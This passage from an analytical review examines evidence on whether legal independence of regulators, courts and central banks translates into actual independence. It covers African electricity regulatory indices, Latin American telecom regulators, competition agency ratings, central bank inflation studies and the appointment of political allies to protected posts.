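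Hanretty and Koop found no effect of political salience, meaning how much politicians care about a subject, in their regression (the coefficient was 0.004, with a standard error of 0.021). However, they cite research in which salience made American legislators more likely to intervene in regulators' decisions, and two studies of agencies in Norway, Ireland and Flanders in which it also mattered.

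That is probably a fault of the measure. Each agency received the score of the ministry it was linked to, from a survey of experts published in 1992, so the score cannot change in response to events such as the arrival of winter bills in Slovenia. Hanretty and Koop's result is good evidence that the heads of regulators linked to prominent ministries do not leave more often over the long run, but it is very little evidence of how a regulator fares during a crisis.

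### Courts

Researchers have asked the same question about courts, using more countries and much longer records. In *Explaining de facto judicial independence*, Hayo and Voigt (2003) scored each country's highest court on its legal protection and on its treatment in practice, including how long judges actually served, how often governments had removed them since 1960, and whether other branches of government carried out the court's rulings. The two scores had a correlation of 0.22 across about 80 countries.

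In a sample of 46 countries, with controls, a 0.1-point difference in legal independence went with a 0.055-point difference in actual independence, both measured from 0 to 1. Income per head and public confidence in the legal system were stronger predictors than the law, though people may trust courts because the courts are independent. In a smaller sample of 30 countries, courts in presidential systems scored 0.24 lower than those in parliamentary ones. Hayo and Voigt reached these models by starting with a long list of candidate variables and removing the insignificant ones, including veto players and press freedom. They also added terms that set aside the Czech Republic and Russia, which fitted badly. Both steps tend to make results look stronger than they would in new data.

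Hayo and Voigt's later paper, *The Long-Term Relationship Between De Jure and De Facto Judicial Independence* (2018), follows up to 87 countries over up to 61 years. An increase of one standard deviation in legal protection was associated with an increase of about 0.06 in actual independence on a 0-to-1 scale. Hayo and Voigt describe this as 0.06 standard deviations, but their coefficients imply that it is closer to 0.2. When they corrected for how closely each year resembles the last, the relationship almost vanished, though it remained statistically significant.

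The positive relationship came mainly from poorer countries. In countries that were OECD members by the early 1970s, it was weaker in the sample starting in 1955 and absent in the one starting in 1975. Courts in these countries already scored close to the maximum, so better laws could raise their scores only slightly. Practice also changed slowly. Right after a change in the law, actual independence stayed flat or fell slightly. A rough calculation from the coefficients suggests that in three of the four versions of the model, practice moved 1% to 1.5% of the remaining distance to its long-run level each year. At 1%, covering half the distance takes about 70 years. The fourth version implies 5% or 6% a year. Hayo and Voigt found little evidence that practice affects the law.

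*Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt, 2021) examines the gap between law and practice directly, using data from 1950 to 2018. Courts very often had less independence in practice than their constitutions provided. The gap was smaller in countries with more veto players, a freer press and more democracy, and larger in countries with more corruption. This brings the evidence on courts closer to Hanretty and Koop's result on veto players. But if countries with many veto players grant judges less independence in law, as Gilardi found for regulators, they will have smaller gaps even if they treat their judges no better.

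Total scores may also hide which provisions work. *Does De Jure Judicial Independence Really Matter?* (Melton and Ginsburg, 2014) found that only the rules on selecting and removing judges improved independence in practice, and that these worked in combination. A rule against dismissal presumably protects independence less if the government can choose a loyal judge in the first place. The same may hold for regulators, but Hanretty and Koop's index leaves out the questions about who appoints the head and the board, so their regression cannot show whether the method of appointment matters in practice.

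*Constitutional rigidity and judicial independence*, a chapter that reviews this research, lists two studies, from 2014 and 2021, that found weakly negative correlations between legal and actual independence.

### Central banks and the countries in the middle

Perhaps the average effect is small because laws work only in some places. *When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) argues that reform should do little where politicians already face strong constraints, because they were not doing much harm before. It should also do little where politicians face almost no constraints, because they can ignore the law or evade it. Reform should have the most effect in the countries in between, where politicians misbehave but cannot disregard a statute.

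Consistent with this, they found that laws making central banks more independent reduced inflation in countries with intermediate constraints and had little or no effect where constraints were strong or weak. Inflation is an outcome, so this finding reflects both whether the laws changed actual independence and whether that change affected inflation. Bolhuis and colleagues' data are more direct but less encouraging, since political exits of governors were almost unrelated to legal independence.

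Hanretty and Koop assumed that each predictor has the same effect everywhere, so their model would miss an effect that is largest where constraints on government are moderate. Constraints are presumably strong in most of Western Europe, where Acemoglu and colleagues would expect a law to add little. The weak results for courts in rich countries also fit this pattern. Melton and Ginsburg's results fit less well, because they found the largest effects in authoritarian regimes as well as where there were checks on the executive. Some authoritarian governments may be constrained enough to count as moderate, but nobody has shown that this reconciles the two sets of results.

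Acemoglu and colleagues also found that government spending tended to rise in the countries where central bank reform had brought inflation down, which they call the "seesaw effect". A government that can no longer have money printed to reward its supporters uses the budget instead. Slovenia's government did something similar when it cut the grid charge through parliament rather than dismissing the rest of the energy regulator's council. Measures like VUL and TOR record who left the council, so they miss interference through legislation.

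## Electricity and telecom regulators in developing countries

Many developing countries have tried to protect regulators by law. They are a harder test of that protection than the countries in Hanretty and Koop's study, where governments mostly obey the law. In the 1990s the World Bank and other lenders urged governments to break up state power companies, bring in private investors, allow competition and create a regulator. Creating a regulator was the most popular of these reforms, and the World Bank (2019) estimates that about 70% of developing countries did it.

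The lenders relied on the credible commitment argument because poor countries needed foreign money for power plants and phone lines. But laws creating independent regulators often failed to reassure investors. Brown, Stern and colleagues, in *Handbook for Evaluating Infrastructure Regulatory Systems* (2006), counted more than 200 new infrastructure regulators in fifteen years and found considerable evidence that they had often disappointed investors and consumers. The World Bank's *Rethinking Power Sector Reform*, a review by Vivien Foster and Anshul Rana, reached a similar conclusion about electricity. Only a handful of developing countries had carried out the whole reform program, regulation in practice often fell well short of theory, and prices that covered costs remained rare.

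In *Charting the Diffusion of Power Sector Reforms across the Developing World*, Foster found that governments tended to pick the easy reforms. Creating a regulator takes only one law, while selling a power company means a fight with its unions and customers. *Rethinking Power Sector Reform in the Developing World* reports that some countries created a regulator while a single state-owned monopoly still ran the whole power system. The credible commitment argument hardly applies there, because there is no private owner to reassure and the government is on both sides of every dispute. Some of these governments may have been preparing for private investors, and others probably wanted to satisfy a lender.

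### Which promises a country can keep

In 1994 Levy and Spiller had already given a reason to expect mixed results. They compared telephone regulation in five countries and found that many different procedures could work, as long as something restrained arbitrary administrative action. Copying another country's procedures therefore achieves little without such restraint.

The World Bank's summary of the five studies, *Regulation, institutions, and commitment in telecommunications*, describes a tension between committing to stable rules and adapting to new circumstances. Some countries can give a regulator wide discretion because their other institutions prevent abuse. Elsewhere, investors will trust only a detailed rule that leaves the regulator little to decide. But under such a rule, a phone company with a guaranteed return has little reason to economize, and a fixed price soon becomes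 too high when equipment gets cheaper.

Britain gave its telecom regulator discretion. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, note that investment jumped even though the country had little experience of regulating utilities and no constitutional protection against a government that changed its mind. One restraint was the phone company's licence, which the regulator could not change over the company's objection without going to the competition authority first. Jamaica relied more on a fixed rule, a licence that specified the rate of return the phone company could earn. Its final court of appeal was the Privy Council in London, which Jamaican ministers could not control.

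This is a persuasive account of why the same statute works in one country and fails in another, but five cases can't establish it. The reasoning may also be circular, because a researcher can usually find some restraint to explain a rise in investment or a missing one to explain a fall. A fair test would measure the restraints before looking at the investment.

Levy and Spiller's argument is also a problem for rankings of regulators, which usually reward the same design everywhere. A country could lose points for sensibly limiting its regulator's discretion.

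### How lenders assess regulators

Brown and colleagues wanted evaluators to look beyond the statute. They distinguished governance (the laws and procedures within which a regulator decides) from substance (what it decides). Their World Bank handbook contains questionnaires, interview guidelines, lists of documents to collect and model terms for hiring evaluators. But interviews take time, and few lenders will pay for an in-depth study of forty countries every two years, so most of the comparative evidence comes from questionnaires.

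*Assessing the governance of electricity regulatory agencies* describes an index that Luis Andrés, José Luis Guasch and colleagues at the World Bank built for electricity regulators in Latin America and the Caribbean. The index covers autonomy, transparency, accountability and regulatory tools, and includes questions about both formal rules and their implementation. The overall score therefore mixes law and practice, so a country with strong laws and weak practice can tie with one that is mediocre at both. Separating the two requires using the team's 18 narrower indexes.

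The World Bank later surveyed 82 countries outside the OECD, about half of them in sub-Saharan Africa, and scored governance and substance separately. In 2021 governance averaged 65% and substance 54%, according to ESMAP, the World Bank's energy assistance program. Countries scored worst on the matters investors care about most. Independence from stakeholders averaged 29%, and regulation of tariffs, the prices that power companies may charge, averaged 37%, according to Africa Energy Portal. Most countries had a method for setting tariffs but often specified it poorly.

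### Africa's Electricity Regulatory Index

Since 2018, the African Development Bank (AfDB) has published the most detailed of these indices. It scores three areas separately, each from 0 to 1.

- Governance has eight indicators about laws and institutions, including the regulator's mandate, independence, accountability and transparency.
- Substance has seven indicators about the regulator's work, including tariffs, licences, technical standards and staff capacity.
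- Outcomes cover the finances of power companies, the quality of their service and access to electricity.

The African Development Bank's *Electricity Regulatory Index for Africa 2021* (2021) gives the formula for the overall score:

overall = √[(governance + substance)/2 × outcomes]

Multiplying the two parts makes it harder for good rules to compensate for bad service. A country with 1 for rules and 0.25 for outcomes gets 0.5 overall, while a simple average would give it 0.625.

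The 2021 averages were 0.736 for governance, 0.575 for substance and 0.339 for outcomes. The table combines governance and substance into one score for rules. The figures for 2022 and 2024 come from later African Development Bank publications, including *Indice de réglementation de l'électricité pour l'Afrique 2024* (2026). For those two years, the rules scores are the lowest values the formula allows, given the other averages.

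| Edition | Countries | Rules | Outcomes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 15 | 0.626 | 0.666 | 0.641 |
| 2020 | 36 | 0.617 | 0.391 | 0.486 |
| 2021 | 43 | 0.656 | 0.339 | 0.454 |
| 2022 | 43 | at least 0.62 | 0.395 | 0.495 |
| 2024 | 43 | at least 0.72 | 0.616 | 0.668 |

The three scales have no common unit, so the differences between the 2021 averages (0.16 between law and practice, and 0.24 between practice and results) don't measure how much is lost at each step. Harder questions about outcomes would widen the second gap even if nothing changed in Africa. It is safer to compare countries on the same scale.

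The substance score also doesn't measure actual independence, because a regulator could publish a tariff method, issue licences and enforce technical standards entirely on a minister's orders and still get full marks. One of the eight governance indicators comes closest to measuring independence, and it was the weakest of the eight in 2021. The AfDB reported that governments and other stakeholders had influence over regulators in 93% of the countries, and thought that the same share needed to amend their laws to make regulators more independent. The matching figures suggest that the AfDB was counting countries whose laws allowed such influence, not cases where a minister had used it.

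Independence makes up an eighth of the governance score, so a country with full marks on the other seven indicators would get 0.875 even if its regulator had no independence. *From Implicit to Explicit* (Twesigye, Dorna and Rodriguez Pardina, 2025) describes a review of the method, which has nearly 270 questions. It reports that the AfDB had never set explicit weights, so the number of questions in each category determined how much it counted, a flaw that Gilardi's index shares. When 56 experts from 24 African countries set the weights instead, the weight of independence rose from 12.5% to 18.2%, more than any other dimension of governance. The rankings barely changed, with more than 97% agreement between old and new. That is reassuring about the choice of weights, but it doesn't show that the underlying answers are accurate, since both versions use the same ones.

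### Nigeria

Nigeria has one of Africa's higher governance scores and some of the world's least reliable electricity. In the 2024 edition, it scored 0.897 for governance, 0.843 for substance and 0.642 for outcomes, including 0.512 for quality of service. The formula gives it an overall score of √(0.870 × 0.642) = 0.747, the figure Radio Nigeria reports. Nigeria ranked 15th of 43 countries.

The economist Taiwo Hassan Odugbemi describes the electricity system behind these scores in allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores Well On Electricity Reform Rankings, but Power Supply Isn't Affordable*. About 85 million Nigerians, or 43% of the population, have no access to the grid. Nigeria's power stations have a combined capacity of at least 12,000 megawatts but generated about 4,500 in 2023, for more than 200 million people. Some surveys counted over 32 power cuts a month. The companies that distribute electricity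 collect about half of what customers owe.

Odugbemi attributes part of this failure to vandalism and ageing equipment, which no regulator could quickly fix. He also blames weak enforcement and political interference with the regulator, both of which concern the regulator's behavior. If he is right, the score of 0.843 for substance is too high, and part of what the index shows as a gap between practice and outcomes is a gap between law and practice.

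The outcome score also looks too high. It is 0.642, slightly above the African average of 0.616, even though Nigeria has such frequent power cuts. The score may reflect good results on something other than reliability, but an investor who relied on it would badly misjudge Nigerian electricity.

Tanzania's governance score raises a similar doubt. According to Eastleigh Voice's *Kenya leaps to top of Africa's electricity regulation index, matching Senegal*, Tanzania ranks ahead of Kenya and behind only Uganda on governance. Yet in 2017 its president overruled the energy regulator on prices, even though the law gave ministries no such power. The high score may be fair today, since Tanzania has had a new president since 2021, but a score for legal design would have been just as high in 2017.

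### Why scores go up

Average outcomes rose by 56% between the 2022 and 2024 editions. The African Development Bank (2025) says this shows that reforms are improving service. Some of the rise may well be real, since a power company's finances can recover within two years if the regulator lets it charge more, but grids and household connections usually improve more slowly.

Eastleigh Voice reports that Kenya's overall score rose from 0.695 to 0.892, while its governance and substance scores rose by a combined 3%. The index formula implies that Kenya's outcome score rose by about 60%. An improvement that large would be more credible if it also appeared in records of power cuts and new connections. The AfDB also expanded its survey for the 2024 edition, so the two scores may not measure the same thing. New participants distorted earlier comparisons as well. Average outcomes fell by half when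 the index grew from 15 countries to 43, and the averages alone don't show how much of that fall occurred in the original countries.

The answers may also be unreliable because of who gave them. In the 2021 edition, regulators answered the questions about governance and substance, and power companies answered those about outcomes. Power companies also answered some of the questions put to regulators, as a check. This helps, but a company that needs the regulator's approval for its next price rise may not want to contradict it, and a state-owned company is under the same politicians as the regulator.

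Countries can also learn what the questionnaire rewards. Africa Energy Portal's *Electricity Regulatory Index for Africa 2022 (ERI)* (2023) reports that thirty countries had amended or passed laws and other instruments that addressed weaknesses the index had identified. This is what the AfDB hoped for, and a regulator with a published tariff method is better than one without. But a country can write a missing document much faster than it can change how ministers behave. Rhoda Mshana, who led the team behind the 2021 edition, gives Liberia as a success in *From Reform to Results* (2025) because its score rose from 0.628 to 0.800, and cites new consumer protection rules, a renewable energy plan and codes for service quality. These are all documents whose effect depends on whether anyone enforces them.

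The AfDB also has conflicting roles. It scores countries, advises them on how to improve, and uses the index to help design energy agreements under Mission 300, a plan by the AfDB and the World Bank to connect 300 million people to electricity. Twelve countries had such agreements in June 2025, and another twenty were preparing them. A government that hopes for a loan therefore has a reason to pass whatever laws raise its score. Gilardi found that European governments sometimes created regulators for their symbolic value even without a loan at stake, so African governments presumably have a stronger incentive to do the same.

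The 2026 edition should be more rigorous. In November 2026, more than 90 people from regulators, power companies and other bodies met in Senegal to check its data, according to allAfrica's *Les régulateurs africains réunis au Sénégal pour valider les données de l'Indice* (2026). They examined supporting documents and discussed explicit weights. Documents can prove that a tariff code exists, but they are unlikely to record a minister telling a regulator to ignore it.

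### Telecom regulators in Latin America

Researchers have compared the law with what happened to regulators in Latin America. In *Regulatory governance in the Latin American telecommunications sector*, Luis Gutiérrez scored telecom regulation in 25 countries from 1980 to 2001 on features such as autonomy, accountability and the type of law that created the regulator. He concluded that most of the countries had adopted strong reforms of the kind experts recommended.

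Montoya and Trillas (2009), in *The measurement of regulator independence in practice*, built two indices from the histories of telecom regulators in 23 of the region's countries. They found that legal indices can partly misrepresent a government's ability to commit itself. Jordana and Ramió found that the region's regulators lag behind Western Europe's on turnover, but their results do not show whether the statutes are responsible.

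Trillas and Montoya (2011), in *Commitment and Regulatory Independence in Practice in Latin American and Caribbean Countries*, argue that legal independence moves the commitment problem without solving it. Instead of trusting the government not to cut prices, investors must trust it not to replace the regulator with someone who will. This is still an improvement if sacking a regulator is more visible or takes longer than cutting a price, but investors gain almost nothing in a country where presidents routinely change regulators.

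Turnover is also useful in these studies. *The degree of commitment to regulator independence*, which covers 1990 to 2004, combines legal scores with evidence of independence in practice. It finds that independence improved the telecom sector's performance and that legal scores alone seem to understate the effect. Ordinary measurement error could explain this. If half of the variation in legal scores is unrelated to regulators' actual independence, a simple regression on those scores will find only half of the true effect.

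### Investment, capacity and access

In *Independent regulators*, Trillas and Montoya found that legal and actual independence together had a positive but probably modest effect on how many people had a phone connection. They also tried to correct for reverse causation. A government may create an independent regulator because investors are staying away, which would make independence look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. The usual remedy is to find something that affects investment only through its effect on independence, but there are few good candidates, and Trillas and Montoya admit that the ones they used were far from perfect. Their figures on the vulnerability of regulators stop in 2010, well before Mexico abolished its telecom regulator.

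Gutiérrez also linked better regulation to larger phone networks and more efficient companies in Latin America. For electricity, the best-known study is by John Cubbin and Jon Stern, who followed 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. They compared each country with itself over time and controlled for privatization and competition. Countries had more generating capacity per person after they passed a regulatory law and strengthened the regulator's design, and the effect kept growing for more than ten years.

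Andres, Guasch and Lopez Azumendi, in *Regulatory Governance and Sector Performance*, reached a similar result with data on 250 Latin American electricity companies. Companies performed better under well-governed regulators, and the benefit increased as the regulator gained experience, which fits the idea that regulators build a reputation over time. But a regulator's age goes up every year, as do many other things in a growing economy. Unless the model allows for each country's own trend, the estimated benefit of experience may include growth that would have happened anyway.

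Other results are less favorable. *Institutional Governance and Performance in the Electricity Sector* (2018), an Inter-American Development Bank paper on the same region, found no correlation between its overall measure of governance and either access to electricity or affordability. *Do independent regulatory authorities impact electricity supply in Sub-Saharan Africa?* (Kogueda, Bassongui and Bendoma, 2025) found that independent regulators improved the allocation of electricity services in rural areas, particularly in unstable countries, but did not make power companies significantly more efficient.

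The conflict over Latin America may be smaller than it looks. A regulator that resists politicians will often raise prices to cover costs, as investors want. The companies then have more money to maintain their networks, but poor households find electricity harder to afford. In the AfDB's 2021 survey, average prices did not reflect the power companies' costs in 67% of countries, so many African regulators had not yet faced this trade-off. A third of the countries had no method for setting tariffs, and most regulators that had one could not fully apply it.

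## Whether independent regulators decide differently

Investment and access to electricity depend on much besides the regulator, so they are weak evidence of how an agency's head decides a case. Researchers in rich democracies have studied decisions more directly, but they have produced few such studies of regulators, and the main ones use the statute to measure independence.

### The quality of competition agencies' work

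Koop and Hanretty, who built the latent trait model of statutes, ran the most direct test in *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making*. They studied agencies that police cartels, mergers and dominant firms in 30 OECD countries from 2005 to 2014. They measured the quality of decision-making by the one-to-five star ratings that the trade publication Global Competition Review gives these agencies each year. The publication surveys people who deal with the agencies, mostly lawyers and economists, and its staff add their own judgment. An agency earns stars for good economic analysis, winning in court and taking on politically sensitive targets such as former state monopolies. The publication deliberately leaves the performance of the economy out of the ratings.

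Agencies with more formal independence got better ratings. With other factors held at their averages, an agency had a 20% chance of four stars or more. Moving it into the top fifth for formal independence raised that chance to just over 40%, a bigger increase than hiring 100 more staff would bring.

Koop and Hanretty scored accountability separately, using eleven legal provisions such as duties to send politicians annual plans, budgets and financial reports. They expected accountability to improve an agency's work, but moving an agency into the top fifth for accountability lowered its chance of four stars to about 12%. The negative effect was not significant in every version of the model, so the safer conclusion is that these duties did not help. The duties may just create paperwork, or agencies may anticipate what the politicians who read the reports would like. Accountability also did not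 significantly strengthen the effect of independence.

The analysis covers 315 observations, each of one agency in one year, but independence differs mostly between countries. Only six countries changed their agency's score by more than 0.2, in a sample where scores run from −3.5 to 2.2. The table compares the last rating under the old rules with the first under the new ones.

| Country and year of change | Independence before | Independence after | Stars before | Stars after |
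|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 2012 | 0.08 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Portugal, 2014 | 0.91 | 1.73 | 3 | 3 |
| Mexico, 2013 | 1.47 | 2.17 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Spain, 2013 | 0.89 | 1.56 | 4 | 4 |
| Netherlands, 2013 | −0.10 | 0.38 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Poland, 2007 | −1.56 | −3.52 | 3 | 2.5 |

The rating moved in the same direction as independence in Greece, Mexico and Poland, stayed the same in Portugal and Spain, and moved in the opposite direction in the Netherlands. Poland's agency was back at three stars by 2014 under the same weak statute. The six cases mildly support Koop and Hanretty, but they are too few to settle much. Germany's Federal Cartel Office rose from four stars to five with a statutory independence score of −1.44, so a high rating doesn't require a strong statute.

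Agencies get higher ratings for pursuing politically sensitive cases, so the ratings partly measure actual independence. The result may therefore show that legal protection makes agencies bolder rather than better at analysis. Either effect would change what they decide.

### Foreign investment and consumer prices

Guidi (2015), in *The Impact of Independence on Regulatory Outcomes*, found that the formal independence of competition agencies had no statistically significant effect on foreign investment or consumer prices, whether he controlled for economic conditions, political institutions or both. He scored agencies in 27 EU countries from 1993 to 2009 on 34 indicators, and gave zero to countries with no independent agency. He reasoned that if independence makes a government's promises credible, foreigners should invest more, because they need not fear that the agency will favor national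 firms. Consumer prices should also be lower, because firms will expect the agency to punish cartels.

The EU suits this test because the agencies enforce very similar rules and differ mainly in how their governments designed them. But the outcomes Guidi measured are too broad. A competition agency influences prices in a few concentrated industries, and Guidi himself suggests that these industries may be too small a part of the economy for an effect to show. He also measured prices by annual inflation, which depends far more on the central bank.

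The estimate for investment is very imprecise. In his fullest model, going from no agency to a fully independent one raised foreign investment by about 6% of GDP, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −10% to +22%, so the result doesn't rule out a large positive effect. None of the economic or political controls in that model explained investment either.

Guidi did not test enforcement itself. He considered counting investigations and decisions, but agencies define an investigation differently, and a count would give a minor case the same weight as a ruling against a multinational. It would also exclude the years before an agency existed. These are good reasons not to use a count, but without a measure of enforcement, his study does not contradict Koop and Hanretty's. Independent agencies could do better work without visibly affecting national inflation. In a later summary for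 a general audience, Guidi accepted that actual independence might matter where formal independence did not, but thought that even then people had greatly overestimated the power of independence.

### What rival phone companies paid

A new phone company must pay the old monopoly to deliver calls to the monopoly's customers, and the regulator influences this charge, called the interconnection rate. If the state still owns the monopoly, ministers gain from a high rate. *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* (Edwards and Waverman, 2006) uses this conflict of interest to test whether a regulator's independence affects the rate. It compares rates in 15 EU countries from 1997 to 2003 and scores each regulator's independence from 0 to 12 by adding up twelve features of its design.

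State ownership raised the rate, and independence reduced that advantage. In the version of the model they preferred, the extra charge that a fully state-owned company enjoyed over a fully private one was

extra charge = 2.618 − 0.344 × independence score

in eurocents per minute. At the average score of about 6.5, this gives 0.38 cents. Luxembourg's phone company belonged entirely to the state throughout, and its regulator's score rose from 4.5 in 1998 to 5.5 in 2003, so the predicted extra charge fell from 1.07 to 0.73 cents. It disappears at a score of about 7.6. Where the company was fully private, independence made no significant difference, which makes sense if the government then had no financial reason to interfere.

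This pattern is more persuasive than a simple link between independence and low rates because it appears where, in theory, politicians should want to interfere. A simpler model gave a smaller effect in the same direction, 0.20 cents for each extra feature. An earlier study by Bauer found that state ownership raised rates and that independence did not offset this. He had only 15 observations, one for each country in 2000, so his result is weak evidence against the later one.

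The main doubt is about the index, which counts powers as independence and also gives points for adequate staff and budget and for having operated for two years. Seven of the 15 regulators gained a point between 1998 and 2003 just by reaching two years of operation. Edwards and Waverman got similar results when they dropped any one of the twelve features, but dropping all the features about capacity together could still change the results. This matters because Koop and Hanretty found that an agency's powers had their own strong effect on its ratings, about as large as that of independence.

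### Central banks and inflation

The longest-running test concerns central banks. A government may promise low inflation, wait for firms and unions to agree wages on that basis, and then cut interest rates to create jobs before an election. Unions that foresee this will demand higher wages from the start, so the country gets higher inflation without a lasting gain in jobs. A central bank that faces no election should find the promise easier to keep.

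Early studies found that countries whose central banks had more legal independence had lower inflation, but this link was mostly absent in developing countries. The turnover rate of central bank governors predicted inflation in both rich and developing countries, although later research found that high inflation itself causes governors to lose their jobs.

Recent estimates reverse the finding about rich countries. Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli (2025), in *Long run inflation*, followed 134 countries between 1972 and 2023, using the legal scores that Romelli (2024) updated in *Trends in central bank independence*. Inflation this year depends partly on inflation last year, so a reform that lowers it a little at first keeps lowering it later:

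long-run effect = initial effect / (1 − persistence)

Persistence was about 0.65, so the long-run effect is nearly three times the initial one, and most of it appears within ten years. Moving from 0.25 to 0.75 on the 0-to-1 legal index lowered long-run annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.2 in developing ones.

That is a very large reform. Between the 1970s and 2018–2023, the average score rose by 0.29 in advanced economies and 0.18 in developing ones. Reforms of those sizes would lower inflation by about 2.1 points in advanced economies and 3.6 points in developing ones, a much narrower gap than the larger reform would produce. Athanasopoulos and colleagues think earlier studies missed the effect in developing countries partly because more than half of the reforms there came after 2009. Reforms may also take longer to win trust where the central bank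 started with little credibility.

Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (2025), examined how much faster the money supply grew than the economy. Large reforms reduced this excess by about 2 or 3 percentage points after ten years. The link came mainly from reforms before 2001, and it was significant in democracies but not in autocracies. It was weak or absent in countries where the central bank had an inflation target, perhaps because the target already provided much of the same restraint on money growth.

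These two studies share an author and a legal index, so they are not fully separate evidence. The choice of index can matter. Eijffinger and de Haan's *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026) shows that legal indices give some central banks very different scores, even though most of these indices derive from the 1992 index by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti.

### Separating independence from everything else

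Governments often create a regulator at the same time as they open its market to competition. Most EU countries fully opened their telecom markets on 1 January 1998, when many of the regulators were new. If prices then fell, competition may be the cause. For comparison, researchers would need periods of several years when markets were open but had no independent regulator, and Koop and Hanretty point out that very few such periods exist. Partly for this reason, they studied competition agencies, which mostly correct markets that already exist.

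A second difficulty is that governments choose how much independence to grant, so a law may look effective only because the government that passed it already meant to leave its regulator alone. But Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger statutes to compensate, which would make the law look less effective than it is. Britain's telecom regulator scored 5.75 on their index, below the average, though most industry experts considered it the EU's model of independence.

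Edwards and Waverman tried to remove this bias by replacing each score with a prediction based on whether it fell in the bottom, middle or top third of the sample. This is unconvincing, because whatever leads a country to write a strong statute also puts it in the top third. The link between independence and lower rates also appeared when they looked only at changes within countries, which is better evidence.

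The central bank researchers used the independence of other central banks in the region to help predict reforms. This is a better approach, since a country's neighbors can push it to reform regardless of what its own government intends. But it works only if the neighbors' central banks have no other effect on the country's inflation, which is doubtful where neighbors trade a lot or tie their currencies together.

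Firms also respond to independence, which makes prices hard to interpret. *Capital Structure and Regulation* (Bortolotti, Cambini and colleagues, 2010) found that European utilities tended to borrow more if they were privately controlled and had an independent regulator, and that heavier borrowing led to higher regulated prices. The paper argues that firms use debt strategically, presumably because a regulator hesitates to push an indebted company towards bankruptcy. High prices under an independent regulator could therefore mean either that the regulator is keeping its promises to investors or that firms have learned to manipulate it.

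### Legal or actual independence

None of the three main studies of regulators measured actual independence, so they cannot show whether it predicts decisions better than legal independence does. For central banks, the answer depends on how researchers measure actual independence.

When Jung and colleagues replaced legal independence with governor turnover, they found no relationship with money growth or credibility. They still found none when they counted only governors who left before their terms ended, or when they averaged over periods of three to ten years. On this evidence, legal independence is a better predictor than a simple count of departures.

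Bolhuis and colleagues got the opposite result by finding out why each governor left and who came next. Long-term inflation expectations were about one percentage point above target in countries where most changes of governor were politically motivated, and more than two points above where nearly all were. Legal independence had no such relationship with expectations in the same countries.

They also found a change in decisions. After the announcement of a politically motivated change of governor, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose and the economy grew faster for a while. The size of the effect depended on the new governor's views. Long-term inflation expectations rose by 0.5 to 1 point within two years when those views were unorthodox, such as favoring close coordination with the government's budget policy, but did not move when the political appointee was orthodox.

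Bolhuis and colleagues presumably knew how inflation had turned out in places like Turkey when they classified these cases, which could have influenced their judgment. Most of the advanced economies in their data had no politically motivated changes, so the result rests largely on emerging markets. It does fit earlier work they cite by Vuletin and Zhu, who separated early removals and replacements by government allies from routine turnover and found that only the first two raised inflation.

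For regulators in rich democracies, the statute is still the only measure of independence that researchers have properly tested against decisions. Across many agencies and years, it predicts those decisions moderately well. For a single agency over the next year or two, it is probably more useful to know why the last head left and whether the new one is an ally of the government.

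## Appointing political allies to protected posts

The law may forbid a minister to give a regulatory agency orders, dismiss its head or overturn her decisions, but the government usually appoints the head. If the minister picks someone who already shares his views, he may get the decisions he wants without breaking any rule.

Legal protection makes the choice of agency head matter much more to the minister. Suppose an ally at the head of the Grid Commission would decide 10 cases in 100 against the minister's wishes, and a neutral expert would decide 40 against them. If the minister can reverse nine out of ten unwelcome decisions, he is left with one under the ally and four under the expert, a difference of three. If legal protection prevents him from reversing any, the difference is 30.

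Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, derives this prediction by reversing the "ally principle", the idea that politicians give more freedom to people who share their preferences. Once the law has granted the freedom, he argues, politicians have more reason to look for such people.

He also gives two reasons to expect the opposite. Strong statutes may divide the power of appointment among several actors or give it to parliament, so a single minister may be unable to get his candidate through. And a government that created an independent regulator to reassure investors would reassure them less if it gave the job to a party colleague. Protection therefore makes an ally more valuable but also makes it more damaging to be seen appointing one, and only data can show which effect is larger.

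### Party ties among 700 appointees

Ennser-Jedenastik collected data on over 700 people appointed between 1996 and 2013 to lead more than 100 agencies in 16 Western European countries. They were agency heads, deputy heads and board members in the seven sectors that Gilardi's index covers. An appointee had party ties if he or she met any of these conditions:

- had held public office for a party, or an office within one
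- had stood for election as a party's candidate
- had worked as an aide to party politicians
- was a party member
- was "close to a party" according to the press.

The last condition decided only a few cases, and the results were the same without them. Appointees counted as government allies if their party was in government when they got the job. Some people keep their party ties private, so the true share of allies is probably somewhat higher.

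Ennser-Jedenastik measured legal protection by averaging Gilardi's scores for the agency head and the board, leaving out the rest of the index. Government allies were 14% of appointees in the least independent fifth of agencies, between 20% and 22% in the next three fifths, and 35% in the most independent fifth, so most of the increase came between the top two fifths.

The pattern held in a regression that adjusted for the agency's age and staff, the rule of law, veto players, the year, and other differences between countries and agencies. In this model, the probability that a deputy or board member at an otherwise typical agency is a government ally rises from 3% at the lowest protection score to 26% at the highest. The odds of being an ally (the probability of being one divided by the probability of not being one) are almost three times as high for agency heads, so their probability rises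 from about 9% to about 51%. Governments seem to want allies most in the most powerful jobs, as one would expect if they are seeking control.

The link between legal independence and political appointments could reflect differences between countries. Half of the Austrian appointees and 41% of the French were government allies, but Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Luxembourg had none. In countries with very partisan administrations, governments may write strong statutes because nobody trusts them, in which case politicization would be causing the legal protection. Ennser-Jedenastik reports that the relationship also appears among agencies within the same country, which makes this explanation less likely.

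Habit still matters, though. One of the Austrian appointees, Heinrich Traumüller, became head of the financial regulator after serving as chief of staff to the minister Karl-Heinz Grasser, according to scilog, the Austrian Science Fund's magazine. But Austrian ministers also promote their former aides inside the ministries, and a lack of formal control can't explain those appointments, because ministers can give orders there. *From ministerial cabinet to department head* (2026), which covers 547 appointments, found that the share of department heads who had worked in a minister's private office rose from roughly 10% in the 1970s to around 40% in recent years.

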